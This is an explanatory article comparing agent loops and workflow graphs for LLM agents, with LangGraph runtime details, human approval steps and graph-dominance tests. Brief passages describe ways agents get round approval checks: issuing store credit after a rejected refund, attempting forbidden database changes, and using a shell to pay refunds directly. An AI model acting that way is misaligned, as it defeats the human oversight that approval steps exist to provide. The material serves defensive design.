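# Graph-Structured Control Flow and Human Approval Steps in LLM Agents

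## How an agent loop works, and who decides the next step

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task through actions such as searching files, querying a database or moving money. The model chooses the actions and ordinary code performs them. Developers build these programs in two main ways. In an agent loop, the model chooses each step until it stops. In a workflow graph, a developer defines the permitted steps and moves between them, and the model works within that structure. Either design can include an approval step, where the run pauses until a reviewer accepts, edits or rejects what the agent proposes.

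An online shop's support agent might have four tools, which look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and email the customer. The first two change nothing. The other two have side effects, meaning changes outside the program, and nobody can unsend an email. Most of the arguments about how to structure agents and when to involve a person arise even with an agent this simple.

### Models, tool calls and context windows

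A language model takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the prompt into tokens (integers that index into the model's vocabulary), the model produces new tokens, and software turns those back into text. On its own, the model cannot query a database or pay anyone.

Tool calls let a model request actions. Along with the prompt, the developer sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then respond with a structured request instead of prose, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the matching function and adds the output to the prompt for the next call. The natural place to put a check is after the model makes the request and before the program runs the function.

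The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, input and output together. The program typically resends the whole history with each call, including instructions, messages, and earlier tool calls and their results, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can run out of room, as Bolin points out. The usual remedy is compaction, in which software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the toolkit sends with every request. A rule like "ask before refunding more than $200" should therefore be in that file, not only in the first message.

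### The loop, turn by turn

The core of an agent loop fits in ten lines:

```
messages = [instructions, tool_definitions, customer_message]
for turn in range(MAX_TURNS):
    reply = call_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return reply.text            # no tool request: the run ends
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
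        messages.append(result)
raise TurnLimitReached
```

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. A normal run goes like this:

1. The model requests `look_up_order` for order 4417. The program queries the shop's database and appends the answer: one kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago.
2. The model requests `read_refund_policy`. The program appends the policy text, which allows a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.
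3. The model requests `issue_refund` for $60. The program calls the payment service, the money leaves the shop's account, and the program appends a confirmation.
4. The model requests `send_email` with a short apology and the refund amount. The program sends it.
5. The model produces a sentence of plain text and no tool request. The program returns the sentence and the run ends.

The code doesn't require the model to check the policy before issuing the refund. The model produced that order, perhaps because the instructions specified it or because it is sensible. If the model had requested `issue_refund` on the first turn, the program would have paid the refund. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents its Copilot command-line agent, describes the program in this arrangement as "purely mechanical", executing whatever tools the model requests and then calling the model again.

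Vendors count turns differently, so "at most ten turns" can mean quite different amounts of work in different products. GitHub counts every model call as a turn, as the list above does. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include many model calls. The turn limit in Anthropic's toolkit counts only the turns that use tools.

### Where the loop comes from, and what stops it

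The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct* (short for "reasoning" and "acting"). They prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples in which a person had written repeated sequences of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. The model then followed the same format on new problems. For question answering, it had three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a string on the current page, and finish with an answer.

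ReAct's results were mixed on question answering and strong on interactive tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same method without written thoughts and 29.4% for written reasoning without access to Wikipedia. On the fact-checking benchmark Fever, ReAct scored 60.9% and reasoning alone scored 56.3%. ReAct also beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based game and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site.

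*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for these gains. It reports that, in tasks like the text game, performance came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the problem at hand, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan well, but it largely does not affect the loop as a way of organising a program, which is the part of ReAct that lasted. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure.

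ReAct agents also had trouble stopping. Yao and colleagues saw the model repeat its previous thoughts and actions without finding a way out, often enough that they identified this as an error pattern specific to ReAct. They capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever after finding that more steps did not help. Newer agents also repeat themselves. Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which failing runs of three software agents showed repetitive action cycles, and separate measurements in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

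A current agent loop ends normally when the model replies without requesting a tool. That reply may be an answer or, as Bolin notes, a follow-up question for the user. It is weak evidence that the agent has done the job, because a model can write that a refund is on its way without having called `issue_refund`. GitHub therefore has one signal that fires whenever the loop ends and another that fires only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. In the unattended mode of GitHub's agent, if the loop ends without that mark, the program inserts a message telling the model to keep working, and the loop starts again.

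Everything else that ends a run comes from outside the model. Errors and cancelled requests end a run, and Anthropic's toolkit offers limits on tool-using turns and on spending, neither set by default. These limits control cost, but they can stop the agent partway through a task. With `MAX_TURNS` set to three, the shop's agent would refund the kettle and stop before telling the customer.

### Who picks the next step

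Control flow is the set of rules that determine which step of a program runs next. For agents, it is useful to distinguish the points where the model applies those rules from the points where code that a developer wrote in advance does.

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divided "agentic systems" into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Much of the field has used this distinction since. The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary also titled *Building effective agents*, welcomed the definition mainly because people use the word "agent" in many senses and tend to assume that everyone else shares theirs. In everyday use, "agent" still covers both of Anthropic's categories, so a workflow graph with a model inside it is an LLM agent in that broad sense.

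In a workflow version of the shop's agent, code looks up the order, fetches the policy, and then compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit. If the order qualifies, code calls the payment service, and the email comes last. The model still interprets "it came smashed to bits" as a damage claim and writes the apology, but it cannot reach the payment step before the policy check. However, the developer must foresee the cases. This workflow has no path for a customer who wants a replacement lid instead of a refund unless someone has added one, whereas a loop with suitable tools might handle the request.

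Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict the number of steps. It also advised developers to try a single model call before using either.

In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and states that most production systems combine the two. Vendors' documentation is weak evidence of what production systems do, but source code supports the same conclusion. Rombaut sorted the 13 coding agents by what drives the loop, which he considers arguably the most fundamental architectural distinction among them. In nine, the model selects the tools and steers the exploration. In two, code sequences the phases and calls the model at fixed points. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model has no tools to call. The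 last, Prometheus, is a hybrid in which the model picks its own tools within each step of a graph, while code controls the moves between steps, for instance by checking whether an earlier step reproduced the bug. Eleven of the 13 combine several kinds of loop. The sample covers only open-source coding agents, and Rombaut did not measure performance, so these counts describe what developers build but do not show what works best.

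Deployed systems in other industries also seem to give the model fairly limited autonomy. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers interpret this as organisations knowingly giving up some capability for control. They recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and models have improved a good deal since, so the percentage describes that sample at that time and may not match the current rate.

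In some newer designs, the model can write the control flow itself, so the path is fixed before the run begins, but not by a developer. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature of its coding agent in which the model writes a script for the task and a separate runtime executes it, launching dozens or hundreds of subagents. The script determines each next step during the run. For example, a shop with 500 refund requests after a faulty batch of kettles could have the model settle the procedure once and have code apply it to each request.

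Drawing a program as a graph also does not take any decisions away from the model. LangChain's *Workflows and agents*, documentation for the widely used LangGraph library, writes the plain agent loop as a graph with two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs tools. A conditional edge, a transition that the program chooses at run time, leads from the model to the tools if the model has requested any and to the end if it has not. The same page gives an equivalent version as a `while` loop. In both versions, the model has exactly as much freedom as in the ten lines above. How much a graph limits the model depends on how many of the choices its edges settle.

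### Graphs, checkpoints and approval steps

A graph, a checkpoint and an approval step do different things, though people often treat them as a single feature, partly because the same libraries supply all three. A graph restricts which step can come next. A checkpoint saves the run's state so that a program can resume after a crash or a developer can inspect what happened. An approval step withholds an action until a reviewer has decided on it.

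The term "checkpoint" can be confusing. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that agents can "pause for human feedback at checkpoints", which suggests that a checkpoint is a point where a person reviews the work. Microsoft's documentation describes checkpoints as a way to recover from partial failure and lists human review separately. In that sense, a program can save a checkpoint after every step without anyone looking at one.

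An approval step does not need a graph. In the ten-line loop, it takes a small change at the point where the program runs the tool:

```
if call.name in NEEDS_APPROVAL and not reviewer_accepts(call):
    result = "The reviewer rejected this action."
else:
    result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
```

With `issue_refund` on the list, the model still decides when to propose a refund, but the refund isn't issued until a person approves it. Coding agents constantly use this form of approval, as a permission prompt on a single tool call. According to Anthropic, after a refusal the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach could be a problem if the shop's agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, because it might issue credit in place of the refused refund.

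OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a fuller example, in which a support agent's `cancel_order` tool requires approval. When the model requests the tool, the program records an interruption instead of running it and returns a state that the application can store. Once the application has approved or rejected the request, the same run continues from that state. The example has no workflow graph, and OpenAI's *Running agents* states that approvals build on the loop and do not replace it. If the reviewer may take hours, the stored state serves as a checkpoint, which is probably why people conflate approval and checkpointing. A pause does not guarantee human review. The sample code prints a notice that approval is required and then approves every pending request itself, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have no reviewer.

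A graph can run with no person involved. In one of LangChain's examples, a model writes a joke and code checks the text for a question mark or an exclamation mark. If the code finds neither, it sends the joke on for two rounds of improvement. The shop could automate its refunds in the same way, with the policy check in code, and that may work well for a $60 kettle. For a $6,000 order, the owner might want the same fixed path but also require a person to approve the refund.

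A developer has to decide when an agent works better with its control flow fixed in code than with the model choosing the next step. The developer must separately decide which of the agent's actions have to wait for a person's approval.

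## How an explicit graph runs an agent

A workflow graph consists of nodes, which do the work, and edges, which determine which node runs next. A node is an ordinary function that might query a database, call a language model once, or contain an entire agent loop. The developer writes the nodes and edges in advance, and a program called a runtime runs the graph for each new task. LangGraph, LangChain's library, is a good example because its developers have described its runtime in unusual detail.

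### The refund agent as a graph

LangChain's *Graph API overview* distinguishes two kinds of edge. A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the current state and returns the name of the next node. The routing function can be a simple comparison, or it can pass on a choice that a model has just made. If several normal edges lead out of a node, the runtime runs all their destinations at the same time. An edge can also lead back to a node that has already run, creating a cycle that lets the graph retry a step or revise a draft.

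The shop's refund agent could have these edges:

```
graph.add_edge(START, "read_claim")
graph.add_edge("read_claim", "look_up_order")
graph.add_edge("read_claim", "read_policy")
graph.add_edge(["look_up_order", "read_policy"], "check_claim")
graph.add_conditional_edges("check_claim", choose_outcome)
graph.add_edge("issue_refund", "write_email")
graph.add_conditional_edges("write_email", check_draft)
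graph.add_edge("send_email", END)
graph.add_edge("hand_to_staff", END)
```

Only two of these nodes call a model. `read_claim` turns the customer's message into an order number and a reason, and `write_email` drafts the reply. Ordinary code does the rest. The square brackets in the fourth line make `check_claim` wait for both of the nodes before it. The two routing functions are also ordinary code:

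```
def choose_outcome(state):
    if state["decision"] == "refund":
        return "issue_refund"
    return "write_email"          # explains why the shop declined

def check_draft(state):
    if amount_matches(state["email"], state["refund"]):
        return "send_email"
    if state["drafts"] < 3:
        return "write_email"      # the cycle
    return "hand_to_staff"
```

Nodes do not call one another. They communicate through the shared state, a set of named fields that every node can read and update:

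```
class State(TypedDict):
    message: str       # the customer's words
    claim: dict        # order number and reason
    order: dict
    policy: dict
    decision: str      # "refund" or "decline"
    refund: int        # dollars paid, 0 at the start
    email: str         # the latest draft
    drafts: Annotated[int, operator.add]
    log: Annotated[list, operator.add]
```

A node returns only the fields it changes. For example, `look_up_order` returns the order and one line for the log, and the runtime leaves the other fields unchanged.

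The last two fields have reducers, which are functions that take a field's current value and a node's update and return the new value. Without a reducer, the update replaces the old value, which suits `email` because only the latest draft matters. The reducer `operator.add` adds numbers and joins lists, so the count goes up by one each time `write_email` returns `drafts: 1`.

Reducers are most useful when two nodes write to the same field at the same time. When `look_up_order` and `read_policy` run together, each returns a log line, and the reducer keeps both. If `log` had no reducer, the runtime would have no rule for combining the two lines, and LangChain's library would stop with an error.

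A field with this kind of reducer is harder to clear, because adding zero to `drafts` or an empty list to `log` changes nothing. Suppose the customer complains about a second order and the shop continues from the saved state of the first conversation, where the model needed two drafts. The model would then get one attempt at the new email before the graph handed the case to staff. LangGraph's `Overwrite` instruction resets such fields.

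An agent loop also has shared state, but usually just one field, the growing list of messages, with "append" as its reducer. Splitting the state into fields lets a developer choose what each model call receives. For example, the prompt for `write_email` can include the claim, the decision and the amount, but leave out the database output. LangChain co-founder Harrison Chase considers this the main practical attraction. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) writes that agents fail more often because the model received the wrong context than because it was too weak, and that workflows make the context easier to control. Chase bases this on experience working with developers and gives no measurements.

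### Find the ready nodes, run them, merge their writes

Nuno Campos of LangChain writes in *Building LangGraph* (2025) that LangGraph keeps each state field in a channel, a named slot with a value and a version number that rises whenever the value changes. Each node also has a hidden control channel that records the state of its incoming edges. When `read_claim` finishes, it writes to the control channels of `look_up_order` and `read_policy`, which is how the edges on the diagram start those nodes.

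The runtime then repeats a cycle of three phases, which LangChain calls plan, execution and update:

1. Plan: the runtime compares the current version of each channel with the version that each subscribed node last saw. A node is ready if something it subscribes to has changed.
2. Execution: the runtime runs all the ready nodes in parallel and gives each one its own copy of the state. A node cannot see what the others are writing.
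3. Update: once all of them have finished, the runtime applies their writes to the channels, using the reducers, and raises the version numbers.

One pass through the three phases is called a super-step. The run ends when the plan phase finds no ready nodes or when the run reaches its super-step limit, which is 25 by default, according to LangChain's JavaScript documentation.

The runtime applies the writes in a fixed order, regardless of which node finished first. Campos reports that an early precursor of LangGraph gave unpredictable results when nodes ran concurrently. Without a fixed order, the order line in the refund agent's log might come first on one run and second on the next, depending on which database was quicker. If a later prompt included the log, the model would then receive different text. With a fixed order, the runtime adds no variation, though the model can still answer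 the same prompt differently on two runs.

LangGraph took this algorithm from Pregel, a system that Google built for computing over huge graphs such as the links between web pages. Malewicz, Austern and colleagues (2010) credit Pregel's overall structure to Leslie Valiant's older Bulk Synchronous Parallel model, in which processors compute separately, exchange results and wait for one another before continuing. In each round, called a superstep, every vertex runs the same function. It can read the messages that other vertices sent in the previous superstep, change its own value and send messages for the next one. A vertex with nothing left to do "votes to halt", and a new message reactivates it. The program ends when every vertex has halted and no messages are in transit.

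In the paper's example, four vertices start with the values 3, 6, 2 and 1, and the goal is for all of them to hold the largest value. Each vertex sends its value to its neighbours and replaces it with any larger value it receives. After one exchange the vertices hold 6, 6, 2 and 6, and after two they all hold 6. Nothing changes in the next superstep, so they all halt.

LangGraph also runs in supersteps, but its graph is the program, usually with a few nodes that each do something different, whereas Pregel's graph is the data and may have billions of vertices. LangGraph's nodes also share state, while the Pregel team deliberately relied on messages alone. The closest thing in Pregel to a reducer is an aggregator, which combines values from many vertices and makes the result available in the next superstep. Malewicz and colleagues advise making an aggregator's operation commutative and associative,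 so that the order and grouping of the values make no difference. LangGraph needs the fixed order because joining lists isn't commutative (the order line followed by the policy line differs from the reverse).

Every super-step lasts as long as its slowest node, which is a drawback of the design. This hardly matters in Pregel, because each machine handles many vertices and the work evens out, but it doesn't even out in an agent with only two active nodes. If the order lookup takes a tenth of a second and a model takes twenty seconds to interpret the policy, any node that needs only the order still waits the full twenty seconds.

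Campos argues that the existing alternatives do not suit agents. Schedulers such as Apache Airflow handle directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), but agents need cycles. Engines such as Temporal, which keep long-running programs alive through crashes, did not stream output to the user, added a delay between steps and slowed down as a run's history grew. These are a vendor's reasons for building its own product, and Campos does not publish timings for the rival systems. Campos goes too far in arguing that a developer who writes an agent as one big `while` loop loses the ability to save it or pause it for a person. OpenAI's toolkit pauses an ordinary agent loop at a tool call and stores its state. Saving and pausing require clear boundaries between steps, which an agent loop also has.

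### One run, with a branch and a retry

Here is the graph handling the cracked kettle from order 4417. Each node also adds a line to the log, which the table omits.

| Super-step | Nodes that run | What they write | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_claim` | claim: order 4417, arrived damaged | `look_up_order` and `read_policy` |
| 2 | `look_up_order`, `read_policy` | order: kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago; policy: damaged goods, 30 days | `check_claim` |
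| 3 | `check_claim` | decision: refund | `issue_refund` |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | refund: 60 | `write_email` |
| 5 | `write_email` | email: a draft that mentions $16; drafts: 1 | `write_email` |
| 6 | `write_email` | email: a draft that mentions $60; drafts: 2 | `send_email` |
| 7 | `send_email` | (log line only) | end |

The graph branches after super-step 3. Code compares the 12 days since the kettle arrived with the 30-day limit, and `choose_outcome` returns `issue_refund`. If the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, the function would have returned `write_email`, and the run would have gone to a polite refusal without passing through the payment node.

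The retry comes after super-step 5, when the model has written the wrong amount. `check_draft` compares the amount in the email with the amount the shop paid and sends the run back for another draft. The cycle contains only `write_email`, so a bad draft triggers one more model call but not a second refund. After three bad drafts, a member of staff takes over.

This run uses three model calls, including one for the second draft. The agent loop in the previous section used five for the same kettle, even though it made no mistakes, because it called the model between every pair of actions. The example is invented, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not a good guide to typical savings.

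The edges above suit a customer with one broken item. A customer with several needs a policy check for each, and the developer cannot know the number in advance. In LangGraph, a conditional edge can return one `Send` for each item, and the runtime then starts that many copies of the same node in parallel, each with its own input. A reducer collects the results. The developer still decides that every item goes through the policy check.

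### The loop as a scheduler with one ready step

Operating systems and factories have long used schedulers, which pick the next job from those that are ready to run. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, applies that idea to agents. Wei describes an agent's execution in terms of two main things: the ready set, meaning the steps that could run now, and the policy, meaning the rule that picks among them. For a graph with nodes V and dependency edges E, the ready set in state S is

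```
U(S) = { v in V : v is ready, and u has executed for every edge (u, v) in E }
```

Wei calls a system a single-ready-unit scheduler if U(S) never contains more than one step, and a multi-ready-unit scheduler if it sometimes does. An agent loop is a single-ready-unit scheduler, because the model produces one action at a time. The policy is the model call, so nobody can read the rule beforehand. The same conversation may lead to different actions on different runs, which makes the policy a relation rather than a function.

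In the refund graph, the ready set contains both `look_up_order` and `read_policy` after `read_claim`, and the runtime always starts both. A shop manager can read the three lines of `choose_outcome` to learn when the agent pays a refund, and a developer can test those lines without calling a model.

Wei's two-way split fits current agent loops less neatly, because many models can request several tools in one reply. Wei treats this as a boundary case. The ready set then contains more than one step, but the model chose those steps, and it might request the two lookups together in one run and one after the other in the next. The argument therefore depends mostly on the policy and how explicit it is, and less on the size of the ready set.

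Two of Wei's other claims need qualification. An agent loop can perform a fallback, although Wei claims that a single-ready-unit scheduler "cannot represent concurrent, conditional, or fallback execution". In Wei's own worked example, a loop writes a patch, two tests fail, and the loop tries a different patch, which passes. The loop had no rule, fixed in advance, that a fallback would happen or how many attempts were allowed. Wei also classes LangGraph's policy as only partly deterministic because model output determines the conditional edges, but that depends on the developer. For example, `choose_outcome` always returns the same node given the same state.

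The formula for U(S) also covers fewer graphs than LangGraph runs. It requires every predecessor of a node to have executed, so `write_email`, which is one of its own predecessors, could never start. That fits Wei's purpose of proposing a stricter design, Graph Harness. A planner produces a DAG before execution, and the plan stays frozen while it runs. If a step fails, the system first retries it, then patches the plan locally, and only then makes a new version of the whole plan. An auditor could see which version governed each action, but the design excludes tasks whose structure becomes clear only during execution.

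Graph Harness is a design proposal. Wei has not implemented it and reports no experiments. In the paper's illustrative example, a bug fix takes 11 turns in an agent loop and 6 rounds in a graph, assuming the planner finds all the parallel steps and the model carries out each one correctly. Wei predicts that larger ready sets will improve performance, with larger gains on complex tasks, and proposes a seven-group experiment to test this. For now, the paper offers a useful vocabulary for comparing designs.

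### The argument over loops and graphs in July 2026

A looser version of this comparison spread on social media in the summer of 2026. In June, *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) had described a new practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". The "loop" in the title is an outer program that repeatedly prompts an agent, and each prompt starts a separate agent loop.

According to Turing Post's *Is graph engineering real*, the programmer Peter Steinberger asked on X on 18 July whether people were still talking about loops or had shifted to graphs. Hamel Husain replied with an article titled "Loop Engineering Is Dead. Enter Graph Engineering." In *Graph Engineering, Without the Hype*, Bouchard calls the episode mostly a meme about inventing terms, but with something real behind it. Bouchard points out in *Graph Engineering Explained* that workflow engines have drawn such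 graphs for a decade, and that the newer development is nodes that can interpret their tasks instead of following fixed rules.

LangChain developers Runkle and Chase (2026) responded within days in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*. They argue that loops are simple graphs, so nobody has to choose between the two. LangChain's own agent loop runs on LangGraph. Runkle and Chase add that agent graphs are usually not DAGs, because production agents retry failed calls, ask users for missing details and revise answers after a check, all of which require cycles. Wei instead accepts a DAG for the sake of control and moves retries into a separate recovery layer.

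Runkle and Chase are right that an agent loop is a graph, as the two-node version in the previous section shows. In Wei's terms, though, the policy in that graph is still the model call, while in the refund graph the developer's code decides when to repeat the loop and when to pay. Asking whether an agent is a loop or a graph is therefore not very useful, because the answer doesn't show whether the model or the code makes these decisions.

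Runkle and Chase make LangGraph and so have an interest in graphs, which makes their counterexample more persuasive. LangChain first built its deep research agent, which investigates open-ended questions, as a predefined graph, but later moved it to a freer agent loop because nobody could lay out the planning and searching in advance. They report that GPT Researcher, a popular open-source project, made the same move. They also describe a software documentation agent that combines a fixed graph with agent loops. Fixed code reads a request from Slack, a single model call classifies it, two nodes run complete agents that each work in their own codebase, and another model call assembles the results. They think this use of whole agents as nodes may be the only new thing about "graph engineering", since agents have only recently become reliable enough for it.

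### Who draws the graph

In the refund example, a developer draws the graph before any customer arrives. This suits a process whose rules the organisation already knows. Microsoft gives the example of customer onboarding, where a company collects information, runs a compliance check, opens the accounts and sends a welcome email. Because the graph already sets out these steps, the model doesn't have to work them out for each customer.

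An optimiser can also search for a good graph before deployment. AFlow, as Wei summarises it, represents a workflow as a graph of model calls and searches for better versions with Monte Carlo tree search. This method scores variations and focuses on those similar to the high scorers, while still testing some unfamiliar ones. GPTSwarm, which Wei also cites, optimises the edges between agents. The shop would have to supply past claims with the correct decisions so that the optimiser could score each graph. The resulting graph might outperform the developer's on those claims, but the shop would still need someone to confirm that it hadn't dropped the policy check.

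The model can build the graph itself once it has seen the task, as with the dynamic workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released them in late May 2026 (Anthropic, *A harness for every task*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says they are suitable for bug hunts across a whole service and migrations of hundreds of files.

The model writes a JavaScript program that does the same job as a graph. In a sample script from Anthropic's documentation, one subagent lists the files that handle web requests, the `pipeline` function starts another subagent for each file to look for missing login checks, and the last line collects the results. This is the same pattern as LangGraph's `Send`. The runtime allows 16 subagents at once by default and 1,000 in a run, which stops a faulty script from launching agents indefinitely.

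A model wrote the rule in this case, but the user can still read the script before launching it, and can save it and run it again later. In Wei's terms, the policy between subagents is explicit, even though each subagent is an ordinary agent loop inside. However, the model may write a bad script. Wei cites WorfBench, a 2025 benchmark on which GPT-4 showed a 15% gap between its ability to plan a sequence of steps and its ability to plan a graph. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

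Source code shows that most developers of coding agents don't define a graph. Rombaut's study of 13 open-source coding agents lists seven that use a plain `while` loop, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. (One sentence in the paper gives eight, but the table names seven.) Cline gets the same result from a function that calls itself after each tool use, and Agentless runs a fixed series of scripts. Only Prometheus uses a compiled graph, built with LangGraph. Wei's survey also found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects use an agent loop.

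Prometheus, an elaborate example, nests its graphs at least four levels deep, from a general one for handling a reported issue down to one for gathering relevant code. It is the only agent of the 13 that gives individual nodes their own tools. The node that edits code has five file tools, while the node that verifies a fix can only run commands. LangGraph's default limit of 25 steps is much too low for some of its graphs. The part that reproduces a bug needs a limit of 150, and runs that compare several candidate fixes need hundreds. Rombaut excluded Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its source code, so the count leaves out the best-known agent whose model writes its own workflows.

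## What a graph guarantees, and how graphs go wrong

Suppose the shop decides that a member of staff must approve every refund. The developer adds a node called `approve_refund`, which pauses the run until someone decides, and changes the routing so that the payment node comes after it:

```
def choose_outcome(state):
    if state["decision"] == "refund":
        return "approve_refund"       # was "issue_refund"
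    return "write_email"

def after_review(state):
    if state["approved"]:
        return "issue_refund"
    return "write_email"

graph.add_conditional_edges("approve_refund", after_review)
```

The only edge into `issue_refund` now comes from `approve_refund`, so every run that reaches the refund node must first pass through the approval node. In graph theory, the approval node *dominates* the refund node. This holds whatever the customer writes or the model produces, because a run can only follow edges that exist. To ensure that a person has approved each refund, `after_review` must also send rejected refunds elsewhere. A developer can test those four lines of code without a model.

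### The deletion test

A developer can check for dominance by deleting the approval node and looking for a route from the start to the refund node. Any route that remains bypasses the approval. If none remains, every route in the original graph goes through the approval node.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. Its program extracts the graph from code written for LangGraph or one of three other frameworks, removes every node where a person decides, and searches from the start for any node that can call a tool listed as sensitive. The search takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. On an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, the program's structural checks took about a tenth of a second.

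The test is most useful after someone changes the graph. Suppose a colleague later adds a fast lane that sends refunds under $20 straight from `check_claim` to `issue_refund`. With the approval node deleted, the search still finds a route to the payment, and the tool prints it, even if no test customer has ever asked for a small refund. The shop may want the fast lane, but it should choose it deliberately. A weaker check in the same tool only looks for a human node somewhere in the graph, so it would pass this graph.

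Cycles need a second test. Suppose the shop adds an edge from `issue_refund` back to itself, for customers with several broken items. The approval node still dominates the refund node, but the second and third refunds go out under the approval given for the first. The developer must therefore also check whether a run can get from the refund node back to itself when the approval node is deleted. In Xavier and colleagues' tool, this can be written as a rule that, after one refund, a review must occur before the next. The tool turns the rule into a machine with three states (idle, waiting for a review, violated) and searches every reachable combination of graph node and machine state.

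These searches include paths that the routing functions would never take, so they can raise false alarms. They miss nothing if the extracted graph is accurate, but it may well not be. For LangGraph, the tool identifies a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would miss a human node called `approve_refund` and raise a false alarm, but it would presumably count `humanise_email` as a human node, which could hide a missing approval step. In the tool's benchmark, 10 of 18 workflows had no human node, but this doesn't show how often real workflows lack approval, because the researchers wrote all 18 themselves and planted defects.

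### The same rule in a prompt

The developer could instead write "always get approval before issuing a refund" in the model's instructions. A good model will usually follow the instruction, but nothing in the program stops the payment when it doesn't.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent whose policy existed only as text. The airline tasks came from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, completed 29.6% of the tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the log would have seen nothing unusual.

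The researchers then added four gates, short functions that compare a proposed change with the database and either allow it or refuse it and give a reason. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment of the same size. The gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs, which suggests that even a much stronger model attempts forbidden changes. But some of those firings may have been mistakes, because one of the four gates had a precision of only 5% on the smaller model.

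A gate can block a known violation every time, but it can't make the agent finish the task, and it covers only the rules that someone has written in code. The gates in this experiment also "fail open", which means that if a gate crashes, the program carries out the proposed change anyway. That was reasonable in a benchmark but would be a poor choice for an approval step.

Enforcement in code also depends on how accurately its trigger condition identifies the actions it should stop. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that runtime checks blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions in 144 scenarios across seven model families. The refund graph doesn't need a test for suspicious refunds because it sends every refund to a person.

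### Nodes and effects

Dominance describes only how execution reaches the `issue_refund` node, but the shop cares about money leaving its account. A graph can therefore pass the deletion test and still allow a payment without proper approval.

The simplest way is through another tool. Suppose the developer replaces `write_email` with an agent loop that has a shell, so that the model can look up shipping details. If the payment service's key is on the same machine, the model could use the shell to request a refund directly. The deletion test would not detect this, because the list of sensitive tools contains `issue_refund` but not the shell. The remedy is to give the key only to the process that runs `issue_refund`. If that isn't possible, the shell belongs on the list too.

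The details of an action can also change after the reviewer has approved it. If `issue_refund` calls a model to write the payment request, the reviewer might approve $60 and the model might then write $600. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of agent runtimes, LangGraph executes whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, while AutoGen's code executor runs exactly the code that the reviewer approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a single execution, so that a change in the target, the amount or the relevant data cancels it. For example, blocking a vendor would cancel an earlier approval of its invoice. The shop can get much of this protection by having `approve_refund` save the order number and amount, and having `issue_refund` pay exactly that amount for that order with no model call in between.

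LangGraph has a further trap. A node can return a `Command`, which updates the state and names the next node in one step. LangChain's *Graph API* warns that any fixed edges from the same node still run. Consider this version of the approval node:

```
def approve_refund(state):
    if reviewer_accepts(state):
        return Command(goto="issue_refund")
    return Command(goto="write_email")

graph.add_edge("approve_refund", "issue_refund")   # left over
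```

When the reviewer rejects the refund, the runtime starts both `write_email` and `issue_refund`, so the customer gets an email refusing the refund but receives the money anyway. The approval node still dominates the refund node, so the graph passes the deletion test.

A developer also has to test the graph that will actually run. LangGraph draws a `Command`'s edges from the destinations the developer declares, so an undeclared jump may be missing from the diagram. Developers can change a graph's edges while a run is paused, and the run resumes on the new graph. Xavier and colleagues' guarantees no longer hold when a graph changes during a run, unless someone checks the new graph.

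### Getting a graph with cycles to stop

If a graph has no cycles, a run can't last longer than its longest path, so it must stop if every node does. A node that contains an agent loop therefore needs its own turn limit. Wei uses the absence of cycles to argue that Graph Harness always terminates, under stated assumptions about scheduling and with a limit on recovery attempts.

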